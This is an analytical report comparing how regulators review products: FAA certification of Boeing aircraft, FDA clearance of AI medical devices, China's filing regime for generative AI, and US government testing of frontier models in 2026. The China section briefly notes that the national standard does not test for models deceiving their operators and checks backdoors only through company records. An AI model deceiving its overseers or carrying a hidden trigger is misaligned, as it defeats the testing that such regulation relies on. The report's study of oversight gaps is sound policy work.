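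The 777-9's recent problems have more to do with its engine supplier, GE Aerospace, which found that a seal was less durable than expected and redesigned it. KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* reports that the new seal needs separate FAA approval, and that GE's finance chief did not expect this to affect the aircraft's planned 2027 entry into service. But the German news report *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* says that Boeing's chief executive has announced further delays because the engine still lacks approval. In *Where Is The Boeing 777X?*, published in November 2026, Aviation Week also expected certification to slip again.

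The FAA is also checking the 777X more closely than it checked the first 737 MAX. According to a library guide from Union College, a technical advisory board is reviewing the design a second time for the agency, as one did before the MAX returned to service. Still, by July 2026 Boeing had completed only half of the planned certification tests, after about 1,700 flights, so even a lenient regulator would have had to wait for the remaining tests or waive them.

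Boeing seems to accept that its own procedures are part of the problem. It has appointed an executive to review how it handles certification, according to Airways' *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification*.

### A direct comparison of Boeing's checks with the FAA's

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA said that quality findings over eight months were comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own. In July 2026, it returned the task to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

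This is a better comparison than most regimes make, because aircraft finished in neighbouring weeks should be equally likely to have faults. If Boeing's staff had missed many more faults than the FAA's, they should have recorded fewer. The before-and-after comparison of certification times has no such control.

The result is still limited. The FAA's announcement gives no counts, so an outsider cannot tell how small a difference the data could have revealed. Boeing's staff also had a strong incentive to be careful during the trial, and similar findings could mean that both groups missed the same faults. Most importantly, an inspector checks a finished aircraft against an approved design, while the engineers who reviewed MCAS had to judge whether the design itself was safe. The FAA could test delegated design review similarly by having its own engineers repeat a random sample of the findings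 without seeing the company's conclusions.

### Which figures from inside the process say more

The FAA should list by subject the findings it keeps rather than delegates, because that would make them more informative. For the 737-7, the FAA says that it performed or directly reviewed "significant work" on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and pilot alerts. This is encouraging because the 737-8 review failed in those areas, but the agency gives no numbers. The list should also show what the FAA kept at the start and at the end, because it can delegate more during the review.

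A count of issue papers shows how often the FAA questioned something, but any regulator will write more of them for an aircraft with many new features. The count is therefore most useful alongside a list of those features. Even then, the FAA may never write an issue paper on a feature that the manufacturer describes as old, as Boeing did with MCAS.

Design changes are stronger evidence, provided the record shows who found the fault. The FAA required three main changes to the 737-7, affecting its flight-control software, alerting system and engine anti-ice system. The agency says they address the 2020 law and recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. Boeing says it discovered the anti-ice problem itself. The changes therefore show that the FAA enforced a higher standard, but they are weak evidence that its engineers have become better at finding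 hidden faults.

Some required improvements also continue after approval. The 737-10's certification triggered one-year and three-year deadlines for safety upgrades across the MAX fleet, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. The FAA (2025) plans to monitor both Boeing and the airlines, so outsiders will be able to check whether the upgrades happen on time.

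The 737 MAX case suggests also counting how many safety concerns the company's representatives raise, what share reach the FAA and what share lead to a change, as well as how often FAA managers overrule their own specialists. These counts would have to come from protected internal reports, since a company or manager that suppresses a concern is unlikely to record it. In the FAA's 2020 survey, 34% of respondents cited fear of retribution as a reason employees don't report safety issues, so a low count could also mean that people were afraid to speak.

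## AI medical devices at the US Food and Drug Administration

Some AI software, such as a program that flags a possible stroke on a brain scan, counts as a medical device, and the FDA must authorise it before a company can sell it. The agency has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices. It publishes figures that the FAA does not, including how many device submissions it refuses and how much of the review time the company used, but these figures cover all devices, with no separate count for AI.

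### Three routes to the market

Most devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The company names a "predicate", a device already legally on the market, and shows that its own device is "substantially equivalent". The two devices must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ only if the differences raise no new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions and the evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

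The company does not have to show that patients do better with the device. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the route does not require prospective testing on people either. A company can, for example, run its program on stored scans and compare the results with expert readings.

A new type of device with no predicate can take the De Novo route if its risks are low or moderate. The company has to show that the device is reasonably safe and effective in its own right, given the controls that the FDA sets for that type. Later devices can use it as a predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route, which usually involves clinical trials.

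A 510(k) review compares each device with an earlier one, called its predicate, so the standard can drift. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warns that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. Suppose a reviewer accepts any program whose tumour detection rate is at most 2 percentage points below its predicate's. If the first program detects 90% of tumours, the fifth program after it could detect only 80%, even though every review applied the same rule. This is a worst case, because companies have reasons to improve on their predicates.

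### What the list of AI devices counts

The FDA's public list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports 1,451 entries a year earlier. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Lee and colleagues note that nearly all the devices on the list came through the 510(k) route.

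The FDA's count of AI devices depends partly on wording, because the agency finds them by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries and classifications. The count also leaves out many AI products used in hospitals. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency regulates only a subset of health care AI as medical devices.

The FDA's list of AI devices contains only authorised ones, so nobody can calculate a pass rate from it. The Medical Futurist reports that the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI by September 2026. The list doesn't show whether the FDA refused such devices or companies never applied. In August the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate generative AI devices.

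### Clearance rates for all devices

FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives results up to 30 June 2026 for all medical devices, not only those that use AI. The table covers submissions received in fiscal 2024, the latest year for which the agency has decided nearly all submissions on both routes. The percentages are shares of the submissions it accepted for review.

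| Route (all devices) | Accepted for review | Cleared or granted | Refused | Withdrawn or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 3,462 | 2,886 (83%) | 141 (4%) | 425 (12%) |
| De Novo | 72 | 29 (40%) | 18 (25%) | 25 (35%) |

The FDA reports clearing 95% of 510(k) submissions and granting 40% of De Novo requests, but it calculates the two rates differently. The De Novo rate counts submissions that the company withdrew or that the FDA deleted because the company didn't answer its questions in time, while the 510(k) rate leaves them out. The rates are 83% for 510(k)s and 40% for De Novo requests if both include these submissions, and 95% and 62% if neither does. A company may withdraw because it expects a refusal or because its plans have changed, so the fairest figure for 510(k)s is between 83% and 95%.

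Full premarket approval is less common. The FDA decided 63 of these applications from fiscal 2024 without an outside expert panel and found 8 of them (13%) not approvable.

The FDA checks 510(k) submissions for completeness before reviewing them. It turned back 20.5% at this check in fiscal 2023, but only 5.4% in fiscal 2024. MedDeviceGuide attributes the drop partly to an electronic template that became mandatory in October 2023, the first month of fiscal 2024. If that is right, the drop is weak evidence that the FDA became less strict.

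### How often the FDA asks for more

When the FDA needs more information on a 510(k), it usually puts the submission on hold and stops its review clock. The days until the company answers count as company days, and the answer starts a new review cycle. The quarterly report does not give the share of submissions that go on hold, but readers can estimate it closely from the other figures.

Radiology submissions are the closest available proxy for AI devices. About 80% of the radiology submissions that the FDA decided in fiscal 2025 had used at least 8 company days, which accrue only during a hold, so at least about 80% had gone on hold. The submissions averaged 1.82 review cycles, and any submission that goes on hold has at least two, so at most 82% had gone on hold. The same reasoning gives a range of 60% to 69% for all 510(k)s, which is consistent with MedDeviceGuide's estimate of about 67%.

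| 510(k)s received in fiscal 2025 | All devices | Radiology office |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted for review | 3,867 | 497 |
| Cleared, as a share of those cleared or refused | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| Average review cycles | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Put on hold at least once (estimate) | 60–69% | 80–82% |
| Average FDA days | 76 | 78 |
| Average company days | 66 | 72 |

The radiology office's figures are an imperfect proxy for AI devices because the office also reviews ordinary scanners. If 76% of the 331 AI devices authorised in 2025 were in radiology, there were about 250 AI radiology devices. The office cleared 456 of its fiscal 2025 submissions, so AI devices probably made up about half of its clearances.

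The radiology office clears a larger share of submissions than the device center as a whole, but it also sends a larger share back. It looks like one of the most lenient offices by its final pass rate, while its first-round pass rate of at most about 20% suggests the opposite. Both rates are consistent with an office that asks many questions that companies can answer, but the quarterly report does not describe the questions.

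The first-round approval rate for new drugs, about 71%, is not comparable with the rate for devices. Drug reviewers can ask questions without ending the round, whereas a formal request to a device company starts a new one.

### FDA days and company days

The FDA's target is to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90 FDA days. For fiscal 2024 submissions, it decided 98.8% within that time, and the average submission took 75 FDA days and 69 company days. At least 40% of the decisions took between 85 and 90 FDA days, so device reviewers, like drug reviewers, often decide just before the deadline. The FDA and the industry also share a goal for total time, including company days, which they missed for that year's submissions.

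Radiology submissions from fiscal 2025 took a median total of between 122 and 166 days. Novel devices took longer. De Novo requests from fiscal 2024 averaged 121 days with the FDA and 126 with the company, and applications for full premarket approval that involved no expert panel averaged 171 days with the FDA and 149 with the company.

The device center lost staff in 2025 and received about 5% more submissions, but it authorised as many as in previous years, according to MedTech Dive. The average number of FDA days per 510(k) hardly changed, which is unsurprising because reviewers work to a 90-day target.

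Most of the difficult 510(k)s from fiscal 2026 are still pending, so the FDA's figures for that year can make review look faster and more lenient than it is. By the end of June 2026, the FDA had decided only 964 of the 2,454 submissions it had accepted from that fiscal year. It had cleared 98.7% of those 964, in an average total time of 87 days, compared with 144 days for fiscal 2024. But analysts at the investment bank BTIG found that the average clearance time rose by seven or eight days in the first half of 2026, MedTech Dive reports.

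### Recalls of AI devices

Two studies matched the FDA's list of AI devices to later recalls. A recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, and does not always remove the product from the market.

In a November 2024 search, Lee and colleagues found that 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once. These devices had 182 recall events, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. They suggest that the 510(k) route may miss early failures.

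The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The earlier study covered devices reviewed between 2008 and 2017, while many AI devices are only a few years old. A device cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its third year, so a young group of devices tends to show a high share of early recalls.

The study's survival estimates correct for this by counting each device only for as long as it has been on the market. In these estimates, 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year. The risk then fell to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Recalls of AI devices therefore tend to come early, which suggests many of the faults existed when the FDA cleared the devices.

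*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 (4.8%) had recalls, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. The two studies are not independent, because their samples come from the same FDA list and must overlap heavily. The difference between their counts of recalled devices, 60 and 43, suggests that matching recalls to devices is error-prone.

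### Does missing clinical evidence lead to recalls?

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that public documents described a clinical performance study for about half of AI devices and stated that a quarter had no such study. Most of the studies were retrospective, and only 2% were randomised trials. Ren and colleagues used the same set of devices to compare recall rates.

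| AI devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. But hardware affects recall rates even more, and a scanner with an AI feature can be recalled for reasons unrelated to the AI. If companies rarely run clinical studies on such scanners, the hardware could explain the association between missing studies and recalls.

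Hardware alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference in recall rates between devices with and without a study. If recalls depended only on whether a device included hardware, the rates in the table would require about 57% of the devices without a study to include hardware, compared with only about 5% of those with one. Such a large difference is possible but seems unlikely.

After adjusting for hardware and many other factors, Ren and colleagues found a much weaker association between clinical studies and recalls. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, they estimate that the chance of recall within a year is 4.9% without a clinical study (uncertainty interval 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). These intervals overlap almost completely. For devices with missing study information, the risk of recall was 1.39 times as high, but with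 an interval of 0.84 to 3.52, the data are compatible with no effect.

However, this analysis may adjust for too much, because it controls for safety problems that users and manufacturers reported after each device went on sale. If poor testing leads to such problems, and they lead to recalls, adjusting for them hides part of the harm from poor testing. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for these reported problems and found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). But they did not adjust for hardware either, so their estimate may be too high. The true effect plausibly lies between the two results.

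Lee and colleagues also found a stronger association between recalls and the type of company. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products quickly. Large companies may also sell more units and have better systems for detecting faults, in which case some of their recalls would reflect diligence.

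Recalls are an incomplete measure of false approvals because somebody has to notice the fault first. If a program misses slightly more tumours than a radiologist would, the problem may go unnoticed. Lunde searched for registered prospective trials of 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025 and could link only 34 of the devices to a trial. Only 3 devices had a study of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Many AI devices only measure an organ or sharpen an image, so a trial of death rates would make little sense for them. But when a program influences treatment, a lack of recalls is weak evidence that it works.

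### Is the clearance rate a sign of laxity?

The FDA refuses only about 1% of radiology submissions, but this does not necessarily mean that it approves almost anything. Most submissions should pass, because the 510(k) route exists for modest changes to known products, and companies choose their own predicate and can discuss their plans with the FDA before they submit.

The FDA center that reviews 510(k) submissions grants only 40% of De Novo requests, so its staff are willing to refuse. It also places a large share of radiology submissions on hold. Together, these facts make it very unlikely that 510(k) review is a formality.

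Neither figure shows that the standard is high enough. The reply depends on the assumption that evidence about the predicate also applies to the new device. This is reasonable for a new version of the same program but much less clear for a competitor's program with the same purpose, because a model trained on different patients can fail in different cases. In Ren and colleagues' study, the most common type of problem reported for recalled devices concerned how people used them, and a test on stored scans would be unlikely to reveal such problems.

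The missing clinical studies therefore support the critic more than the clearance rate does. But they mainly suggest that the standard is low, and reviewers may still be applying it carefully. A direct test of the standard would run a sample of cleared programs and their predicates on the same patient data, unseen by any of the companies.

### Preapproved change plans

A company usually needs a new clearance before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for AI, because a company may want to retrain its model every few months. Since December 2022, the law has allowed companies to include a predetermined change control plan in their submissions. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes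 without another review.

Plans that let manufacturers update a device without a new submission can lower both the pass rate and the number of clearances, even if the FDA is exactly as strict as before. Suppose the FDA receives 100 submissions a year, 60 for new products and 40 for updates. It clears 90% of the new products and all of the updates, so the pass rate is 94%. If plans make 30 of the update submissions unnecessary, the FDA clears 64 of the remaining 70. The pass rate falls to 91%, and the number of clearances falls by about a third.

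One clearance can also cover several versions of a model. If a company retrains its model six times under a plan, seven versions reach patients, but the FDA has reviewed only the first. The FDA has approved the method for testing the other six, and the company runs those tests itself. This is delegated review, like the checks that Boeing's employees make for the FAA. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the planned tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault over six updates is about 6%.

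Recall studies will need to change too, because they measure time from the original clearance. A device that the FDA cleared in 2024 and the company recalled in 2026 may have been running a version that was only a month old.

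## China's registries for algorithms and generative AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), publishes a list of the AI services that have completed its review. By 31 October 2026 the list had 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered another 955 applications built on them, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Unlike the FDA, which publishes how many device submissions it refuses, the CAC does not publish how many companies applied, withdrew or were refused, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate.

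### Two registries and a lighter registration

English-language reports often use "registration" for two systems. The older one is the algorithm registry, created by rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. The rules cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, such as a video app's feed. The company files a description of its algorithm within ten working days after the service starts, and officials then have 30 working days to accept a complete file. Because companies file after launch, an entry in this registry does not mean that anyone approved the product beforehand.

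Generative AI filing is based on interim measures that took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Sabio explains in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that the measures require a security assessment and the algorithm procedures, and that the CAC in practice enforces these requirements through a separate filing for each service. Companies must complete this filing before they launch, which makes it an approval regime, even though the Chinese term, *bei'an*, literally means putting something on record.

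A company that only calls a filed model, for example through an API, can use a lighter procedure by registering its application with a local office.

| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Recommendation, search, ranking and synthesis algorithms | CAC | Within 10 working days after launch |
| Generative AI filing | A model that the company developed, fine-tuned or runs itself | Provincial office, then CAC | Before launch |
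| Local registration | An application that directly calls a filed model | Local office | Before launch |

One product may need more than one of these. In the guide *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Fangda, call this "dual filing" and give the example of a product that combines a generative model with search and ranking algorithms. According to 国家网信办's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026), companies have used a single website for both registries since 9 November 2026. The notice mentions no change to the rules, but the shared website will probably make the two systems even easier to confuse.

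The boundary between filing and local registration is unclear for fine-tuned models. 朱 and 吕 (2026), two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, write in *企业AI备案了吗？* that adding prompts or connecting a knowledge base usually doesn't change a model's status, but substantial retraining can require a new filing. No public rule defines how much retraining counts as substantial.

The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that of 201 filed models in Beijing, 92 were independently developed and 109 were fine-tuned versions of models already on the national list. Officials had already reviewed the underlying models for those 109, much as the FDA has already cleared the predicate device in a 510(k) review, so a high pass rate for such filings would not be surprising.

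### How a service gets onto the list

Sabio gives the most detailed description of the process, writing for AppInChina, a company that sells help with filing. The applicant first asks the CAC office in the province where its Chinese entity is registered for the current requirements, because no public national checklist covers every province. It then prepares a file on the model's design, training methods and training data sources, with licences and contracts as evidence. The file also includes a safety self-assessment, in which the company reports how the model performed on a set of test questions.

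Next, the company gives officials accounts on a working version, which they may test themselves. The officials send questions, and the company corrects what they object to and may have to repeat some tests. If the filing succeeds, the service receives a filing number and appears on the CAC's national list. The company must display the model's name and this number in the product.

According to Sabio, filings are often delayed because the product does not match the paperwork. For example, a safety control described in the filing may be missing or ineffective in the test version. If so, at least some officials try the product rather than only checking that the forms are complete. This is evidence that approval is not automatic, but Sabio sells filing services and does not report how often these mismatches occur.

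Evidence on waiting times is also thin. Sabio says that a full filing can take several months and that no time limit is guaranteed. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average from four months to two by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Filing agents benefit if the process sounds difficult, while city officials want it to sound quick. The two accounts are compatible, but neither separates the time taken by officials from the time taken by the company. If the guidance takes place before formal submission, part of the reduction may only come from starting the count later.

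None of these sources gives the number of correction rounds or failed filings. Some failures may also be counted as successes, because a company that can't get its own model through the filing process could build its product on another company's filed model and register that product locally. Sabio recommends using a filed model as the most practical option for many foreign companies.

The dates on the national list are a poor substitute for real review times. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced filings for the on-device AI of seven phone makers, including Apple, Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung (陈, 张 and colleagues, 2026, *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应*). Seven separate reviews are unlikely to have finished on the same day by chance. The CAC may have held back some completed filings or decided on all seven together.

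### What the tests require

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets the technical baseline for filing. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) contains its full text. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and other AI service providers helped draft the standard. The table shows its main numerical tests.

| Test | Minimum sample | Threshold |
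|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of 31 listed risks (checked by people) | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| The same test, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Model refuses questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Model answers questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data free of illegal or harmful content (checked by people) | 4,000 items per type of data | At least 96% |
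| The same test of training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% |

The company draws the questions from its own banks. The bank for the first two tests must contain at least 2,000 questions, the two refusal banks must contain at least 500 each, and the company must update all of them monthly. The 90% threshold applies to the model's answers before any filter removes or changes them, so users may see fewer bad answers than the test allows.

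A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to be informative. If 88% of a model's answers to the whole bank were acceptable, the model would have only about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on one random sample. But a company that repeated the test ten times with fresh samples and reported the best result would have about a 25% chance of passing. The company could also write easier questions. The detection rate therefore depends heavily on whether officials bring their own questions to the live test, which is unclear from Sabio's account.

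The 90% threshold also applies to all 31 risks combined. For 14 of them, including privacy violations, harm to someone's physical or mental health and grossly inaccurate medical information, the bank needs only 20 questions per risk. If a company included exactly that many in a bank of 2,000, a model could give a bad answer to every question on nine of these risks and still score about 91%, provided it handled all the others perfectly.

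### Strict about political content, thin on other dangers

The other 17 risks must be tested more thoroughly. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each, and the refusal test must cover them all. Eight come under violations of "socialist core values", a category that includes inciting subversion, harming the national image and undermining national unity, but also promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. The remaining nine are forms of discrimination.

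A model can't pass by refusing every sensitive question. The bank of questions it should answer must include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions sampled from it. The model therefore has to discuss these subjects without producing prohibited content, which is harder than blocking them.

By contrast, none of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system, or about a model deceiving its operators. Some dangerous answers would fall under broader headings, such as content prohibited by law, but a company could meet the minimum numbers without testing for these dangers. The standard does address backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, but the assessor is to read the company's plans and records on them, and there is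 no minimum score for the model.

Accounts of the review in practice also suggest that political content is a priority. Yin and colleagues write that the CAC tends to be more cautious about products that rely on foreign services, partly because these often lack controls on sensitive content and mechanisms to promote "positive energy". Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes political requirements as increasingly part of how Chinese AI systems are designed and run. The first account comes from lawyers who advise companies on compliance and the second from a campaigning group, but both are consistent with the standard's text.

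A filing is therefore better evidence that a service handles politically sensitive questions as the government wants than that it would refuse to help with an attack. Even on political questions, the evidence is not conclusive. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter parts are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers. Because filed services are open to the public, researchers could test many of them with the same politically sensitive questions and the same requests for help with an attack.

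### The published counts

The list had 64 services by December 2023 and 302 by the end of 2024, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). It grew by 446 in 2025, to 748, MLex reported in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

The table below breaks down the growth since then and during 2025. It combines the CAC's latest notice with totals from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), TechNode's *China’s generative AI user base hits 515 million, doubling in H1 2025* (2025), GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025) and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The totals for April and June 2026 come from 朱 and 吕 and from Sabio. Some of the additions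 are differences between two totals.

| Period | Services filed | Total filed | Applications registered | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 (three months) | 44 | 346 | 54 | 159 |
| April–June 2025 (three months) | 93 | 439 | 74 | 233 |
| July–August 2025 | 99 | 538 | 38 | 271 |
| September–October 2025 | 73 | 611 | 35 | 306 |
| November–December 2025 | 137 | 748 | 129 | 435 |
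| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

In the first half of 2026, the number of services the CAC added every two months rose from 48 to 72 and then to 120. The rise started from an unusually low point. The CAC had added 137 services in the last two months of 2025, more than in any two-month period since. Early 2025 was also slow, with only 44 filings in three months. Officials may hurry to finish cases before the end of the year, and the Chinese New Year holiday then leaves fewer working days in the next period.

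Comparing the same months of each year avoids most of this problem. The CAC added 309 services from January to October 2025 and 497 in the same months of 2026, an increase of 61%. That is substantial, but much less than the 150% increase from January–February to May–June.

### Why a rise in filings says little about strictness

Suppose officials decided 150 applications in January and February 2026 and accepted 32%, which gives the published figure of 48 filings. At least four changes could have produced the rise to 120 filings in May and June.

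| What changed | Applications decided | Share accepted | New filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, January–February | 150 | 32% | 48 |
| Officials became more lenient | 150 | 80% | 120 |
| Companies prepared better | 150 | 80% | 120 |
| More companies applied | 375 | 32% | 120 |
| Officials cleared a backlog | 375, including 225 old ones | 32% | 120 |

The published counts fit all four explanations equally well. If the CAC also published applications, refusals and withdrawals, an outsider could at least distinguish the first two from the last two.

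If the number of decisions stayed constant, leniency or better preparation could have multiplied filings by 2.5 only if officials had accepted at most 40% of applications in January and February. If they had already accepted 60%, accepting every application would have produced only 80 filings. The actual starting share is unknown, but it could easily have been low if officials sent many applications back for correction.

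A one-off clearance of old applications seems unlikely to explain the whole year. The number of pending applications is roughly monthly arrivals multiplied by the average wait in months. The CAC completed about 37 filings a month in 2025, so if every province had cut its wait from four months to two, as Beijing says it did, the backlog would have shrunk by about 74 applications. That nearly matches the rise in additions from 48 to 120. But additions should have fallen once the backlog was gone, and they rose to 124 and 133.

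Other evidence also suggests that the number of applicants grew. Since September 2025, a technical specification has directed government departments to choose models that are already on the list, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). A development zone in Beijing pays half the cost of using a model, up to 5 million yuan, but only if the model has completed its filing, according to 北京经济技术开发区's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*. Both measures make filing more valuable to developers. Phone makers have also begun to file their on-device services, ten of which joined the list between July and October 2026.

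Companies may also be better prepared. Beijing's guidance is meant to help them prepare, and since November 2025 the national standard has set clear thresholds they can practise against.

Local officials have a motive for leniency, because they present the counts as economic achievements. Beijing's mayor mentioned the city's high number of registered models in his annual report, according to Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026). In Guangdong, 羊城晚报's *三年增长23倍！一图看懂广东备案大模型“加速度* (2026) celebrates growth from 8 filed services to 195 in three years. The provincial offices that first handle applications therefore belong to a system that rewards high totals. But an office can also raise its total by helping applicants, and there is no direct evidence that any office has relaxed its checks.

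The growth in 2026 is probably due mainly to more applicants, though review may also have become looser in a way that can't be detected from the counts.

### Unfiled services and the 2026 campaign

The list also leaves out services whose makers never applied. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against misuse of AI applications, and missing filings and registrations were among the targets of its first phase. 朱 and 吕 describe a company that added a filed model to its own product and assumed that it didn't need to complete a separate procedure. Local officials made it correct the omission.

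In the first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other AI products, about nine times the 1,586 services and applications on the two official lists at the end of June. The 14,000 include products with other violations, such as illegal content, and the published result does not give the number that were unfiled. But if even a tenth were unfiled, there would be nearly as many unfiled products as products that had completed a procedure.

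The campaign probably contributed to the rise in local registrations, which grew from 49 in March and April to 224 in September and October. Filings of models grew more slowly, from 72 to 133. We would expect this pattern if many companies had been calling filed models without registering and now feared a penalty. But registrations had already jumped to 129 at the end of 2025, before the campaign, so other causes clearly contributed too.

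Unfiled services do not seem to face equal enforcement. Yin and colleagues say that the CAC is more likely to take down a service that has many users or produces illegal content. They mention that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, is being prosecuted over pornographic content it generated. A small unfiled service that avoids forbidden subjects may therefore run unnoticed for some time, so the power to refuse approval has less force over such services than over a phone maker or a large chatbot.

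Filed services can also change after approval. The national standard requires companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, and Sabio says they must follow a change procedure if the information in their filing changes. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records only one such change, on a list of more than 1,200 services. Developers often update their models every few months, so many current versions have probably been tested only by the companies that made them.

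## US government review of frontier AI models in 2026

The US government doesn't publish which frontier models it has reviewed, how many it objected to or what rules it applies, whereas the Chinese regulator names every service that completes its review. Officially, no American company needs the government's permission to release a model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks later White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Outsiders have to infer how the government reviews models mostly from these two episodes.

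### Testing agreements and the June order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests models for the government. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what it can do without them.

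CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent institute, NIST. Some covered unreleased models, and others may have covered models already on the market, since the agreements also allow testing after release. NIST describes the aims as better information for the government and "voluntary product improvements", and does not mention any power to stop a release.

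On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licences or preclearance.

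The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, so the order sets no limit on how long the public might wait. It also gives the government no way to refuse if testers find a serious problem on the last day. The FDA had that power during its 60 days under the 1938 drug law.

The 30-day limit was probably a political compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the framework could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short.

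### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

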